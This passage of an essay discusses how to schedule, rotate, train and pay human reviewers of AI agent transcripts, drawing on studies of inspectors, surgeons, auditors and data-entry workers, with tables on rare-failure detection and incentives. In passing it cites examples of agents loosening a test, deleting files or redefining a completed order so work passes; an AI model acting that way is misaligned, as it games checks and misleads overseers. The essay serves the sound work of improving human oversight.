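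Longer stretches on one task may make people more inclined to let things pass. Buser cites a laboratory study in which screeners worked for four hours. They caught fewer threats in the fourth hour than in the first, but also answered faster and raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity did not decline. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive visit in a day.

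Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with worse compliance. A shifting scale should have the opposite effect, since a dirty kitchen should make the next one look clean. Perhaps finding problems makes people look harder for more. If so, a reviewer who has just read about deleted files might be more likely to notice the loosened invoice test. But violation counts don't show how serious the inspectors thought each violation was.

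I would draw two practical lessons for transcript reviewers, one about pace and one about order.

A manageable pace seems more important for transcript reviewers than a strict 20-minute limit. An employer should also shuffle the queue so that the same team's transcripts don't always come at the end of the day.

### A day on one task, a month on several

Reviewers could specialize in one kind of agent, such as coding agents, or move between several. Staats and Gino studied this choice in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (2012), using two and a half years of records from a Japanese bank where 111 people entered data from home-loan applications. The work had several stages, and a computer system moved people to whichever stage had a backlog, so managers weren't giving the most varied work to their best employees.

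Staats and Gino found that repetition made people faster within a day. They estimate that someone who did 100 tasks of one kind would finish the last one 3.7 percent faster than average, compared with 2.3 percent for someone who divided the day among four kinds. Over 10,000 tasks, though, the person with varied experience would work 23 percent faster than the specialist. Switching tasks slows people down at first, but variety may relieve boredom, and people can apply what they learn from one task to another. Staats and Gino suggest that managers keep people on one task for a day and vary the task from day to day.

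This is weak evidence about reviewing. Staats and Gino measured speed because the bank's error rates were low and barely varied. They also exclude work such as surgery and science from their argument. Speed can be a bad sign in a reviewer. In the experiment with silent defects in code, people spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they dealt with the defect.

Software maintenance is somewhat closer to reviewing. *A Matter of Balance* analyzed 5,711 maintenance tasks that 88 people completed, and found that specialization made them more productive and that too much variety could hinder them. A cautious schedule might give a reviewer two or three kinds of agent over a month, with at least a full day on each. A reviewer who has seen a coding agent loosen a test may then recognize the same trick when a sales agent redefines what counts as a completed order.

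### Two days away from the operating room

Reviewers who leave a task may also get worse at it. Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, examined 56,315 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania. In the hospital, 2.72 percent of patients died, and each extra day since the surgeon had last operated raised that risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

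The fall in cost is a clue to what the surgeons were losing. Hockenberry and Helmchen describe the expected cost of an operation as

cost = a + p × r × c

where *a* is the fixed cost, *p* is the chance of a life-threatening complication, *r* is the share of complications that the surgeon notices and treats successfully, and *c* is the cost of treating one. If time away made surgeons slower or clumsier, *c* would rise and operations would cost more. If it made them overlook complications, *r* would fall, so more patients would die but the hospital would spend less. The records fit the second explanation.

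New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) mentions other possible explanations, such as the rest of the surgical team being out of practice, or hospitals scheduling the sickest patients for the surgeon's first day back. Scheduling probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because it was larger among emergency patients, whom surgeons have little chance to select.

In Hockenberry and Helmchen's study, time since a surgeon's last operation of any kind mattered more than time since the last bypass. Other surgery seems to have kept the surgeons in practice, so a reviewer who moves from coding agents to sales agents may lose less skill than one who stops reviewing for a while. But the gaps in this study averaged only about two days. In an earlier Taiwanese study they cite, patients' risk of death was 22 percent higher after a break of more than 15 days between bypass operations than after a break of two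 days or less.

If time away affects reviewers as it does surgeons, they will return from other work reading logs as fast as before but less likely to notice the line that matters. A short set of practice cases on their first morning back would be an easy precaution, though nobody in these studies tested one.

### Skill that stays behind

Some skills depend partly on where a person works. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at more than one hospital. The working-paper version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons. When a surgeon's number of recent operations at a hospital was one standard deviation higher, patients' risk of death there was 0.34 percentage points lower, compared with a typical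 risk of 1.8 percent. The same increase at other hospitals made almost no difference.

Surgeons may do better where they know the staff and equipment, or busy surgeons may have enough influence to get the best nurses and anesthesiologists. Huckman and Pisano found some support for both explanations. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) provides further evidence for the familiarity explanation. Patients having either of two heart procedures were less likely to die within 30 days if the doctor who performed the procedure had worked more with the doctors who cared for them afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in shared experience was associated with 10 to 14 percent lower mortality.

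Reviewers work less closely with others than surgeons do, but they also pick up local knowledge. Someone who has spent a year on the invoicing team's transcripts will know which tests go out of date when tax rules change, and which engineer to ask about a strange edit. On a new team, that reviewer would probably raise more false alarms and miss harmful edits that look harmless to an outsider.

### When the inspector has been there before

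Local knowledge can also make people less critical. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to large companies. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per visit. If someone on the team had audited the supplier before, the expected number fell to 6.2, a drop of about 4 percent.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same supplier and accounted for factories fixing problems between audits. The auditing firm said it assigned auditors by language, availability and qualifications, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the factories that had improved most.

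Returning auditors may focus on the problems they found last time and overlook new ones. They may instead have become friendly with the managers and more lenient towards them. Or they may have learned that something suspicious has an innocent explanation, in which case the lower count would be more accurate. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody knew how many violations each factory really had.

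The drop in violations is small next to the difference in death rates between surgeons with much and little local practice, though the two are hard to compare. It doesn't justify moving every reviewer to a new team every few months. A better option may be to leave reviewers where they are and have an outsider reread some of the transcripts they passed. The outsider should work alone, because the drop appeared even when only one member of an audit team had visited before. Adding a newcomer to a group of regulars might not be enough.

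Training may matter as much as rotation. Each additional auditing-skills course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations found, so two or three courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor.

### Two and a half failures a year

Frequent moves have another cost when a failure is very rare. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts from one team's agents, and a reviewer reads 25,000 of that team's transcripts a year, or about 100 short ones each working day. The reviewer will meet an average of 2.5 such failures a year. The chance of meeting none in *n* transcripts is

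(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000)

A reviewer on a three-month posting reads 6,250 transcripts and has a 54 percent chance of never encountering the failure. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer notices only half of the failures they encounter.

| Length of posting | Average failures met | Chance of meeting none | Chance of noticing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2 | 81% | 90% |
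| 3 months | 0.6 | 54% | 73% |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 8% | 29% |
| 2 years | 5 | 0.7% | 8% |

If a company moves its reviewers to a different team every three months, it could have a team where most reviewers have never noticed the failure they are supposed to catch. This is mainly a problem for failures specific to one team's work. If the next team's agents fail in the same way, a reviewer who moves keeps seeing the failure at the same rate.

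Even in two years on one team, a reviewer will encounter only about five of these rare failures, too few to learn much from. Showing reviewers cases that others have found therefore works much better than extending their postings. If 20 reviewers each read 25,000 transcripts a year, together they will encounter about 50 of these failures. If they catch 20 and everyone studies all 20, each reviewer will see eight times as many as they would encounter alone in a year. The shared cases will tend to be easier to spot, because reviewers can only share failures that someone caught.

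### Sending the strange cases to two specialists

Health systems concentrate rare diseases in specialist centers so that a few doctors see many patients with the same condition. An AI company could do the same by sending every suspected case from its 20 reviewers to two specialists. If all 50 failures reached the specialists and they split them evenly, each would see 25 a year instead of 2.5.

Concentrating on one kind of case may help reviewers regardless of how many cases they see. Cardiovascular Business reports a study of 25,152 surgeons that measured specialization as the share of a surgeon's operations that were of one kind. For four kinds of operation, including heart bypass, patients of the most specialized quarter of surgeons were less likely to die than patients of the least specialized quarter, regardless of how many of those operations the surgeon did. Better surgeons may also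 be freer to specialize, so specialization may not account for the whole difference.

The weakness of this arrangement is that specialists see only what others send them. People with rare diseases typically wait far longer for a diagnosis after first seeing a doctor than they took to see one, and a specialist center can't help a patient whom nobody refers. The next table shows what would reach the specialists if the 20 front-line reviewers had a d′ of 2 and varied only in how much evidence they required before referring a case.

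| Failures that front-line reviewers flag | Real failures per specialist | False alarms per specialist | Failures no specialist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 130 | 45 |
| 40% | 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 60% | 15 | 10,100 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 30,800 | 10 |

In the first row, each specialist encounters no more failures than an ordinary reviewer would, and 45 of the 50 go undetected. Telling reviewers to pass on anything slightly suspicious solves that problem, but as the last row shows, each specialist then receives more transcripts than an ordinary reviewer reads in a year, and only about 1 in 1,500 contains the failure. The specialists would then be at risk from the low-prevalence effect too.

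Specialists are more useful for deciding what a suspicious case is and how serious it is than for finding it. They could grade all the cases to one standard, so that the same failure wouldn't get a 2 from one reviewer and a 7 from another. They could also explain their verdicts to whoever sent the case, which would help the 20 reviewers spot similar failures, since they would otherwise hand over their only examples without learning from them.

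A search for changed tests, or an AI judge, could also send transcripts straight to the specialists. For other kinds of failure, the specialists would still depend on a reviewer to notice something odd and report it.

### Paying people to find almost nothing

Reporting something odd takes effort, and a reviewer who skims will usually not be caught. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton argue that this problem gets worse as AI gets better. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that people need a reason to check work that is nearly always correct, and that the pay needed to keep them diligent rises sharply as failures become rarer. A company might then rationally delay using the AI, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers attentive.

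A simplified example shows where the cost comes from. Suppose that reading a transcript carefully takes effort worth $5 to the reviewer, that careful readers catch every failure, and that skimmers catch none. If money is the only motive, reviewers will skim unless

penalty × share of transcripts with a failure × chance that a miss comes to light ≥ $5

| Transcripts with a failure | Misses that come to light | Penalty needed |
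|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | $500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | $250,000 |

No employer can fine a reviewer $50,000 for one mistake. The penalty would have to be the loss of a large bonus or an unusually well-paid job, which the employer must pay for even in years when nothing goes wrong. Silent failures make the problem worse because so few misses are discovered.

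Seeded cases make it much cheaper to get reviewers to work carefully. If 1 transcript in 50 contains a planted failure and the employer checks every answer, a penalty of $250 is enough. But this gives reviewers an incentive to find the kinds of failure that are planted, and once they know what those are, they can look for them and skim the rest.

Bastani and Cachon's argument is about incentives, but people also work carefully out of pride or concern for others. English mammogram readers kept finding cancers at a steady rate through each batch, although fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer. These readers have to audit their own results and take a test every year, though, so pride wasn't the only thing keeping them careful. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts is also about 90 times rarer than the cancers they found.

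Working hours can create unintended incentives. At the Japanese bank, people worked fastest on Saturdays, when they could go home as soon as they finished. Staats and Gino conclude that the extra speed did not harm quality, but a data entry is easier to check than a verdict that a long transcript is sound. Ibanez and Toffel found that food inspectors cited fewer violations when an inspection might make them finish late. Reviewers should therefore have fixed hours rather than a daily quota, and be able to leave a difficult transcript until the next morning.

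Who pays also matters. In the factory audits, auditors reported about 0.6 fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. That difference was roughly twice the one a returning auditor made. A company that rotates its reviewers but lets the team that built the AI agent set their pay may have addressed only the smaller of the two problems.
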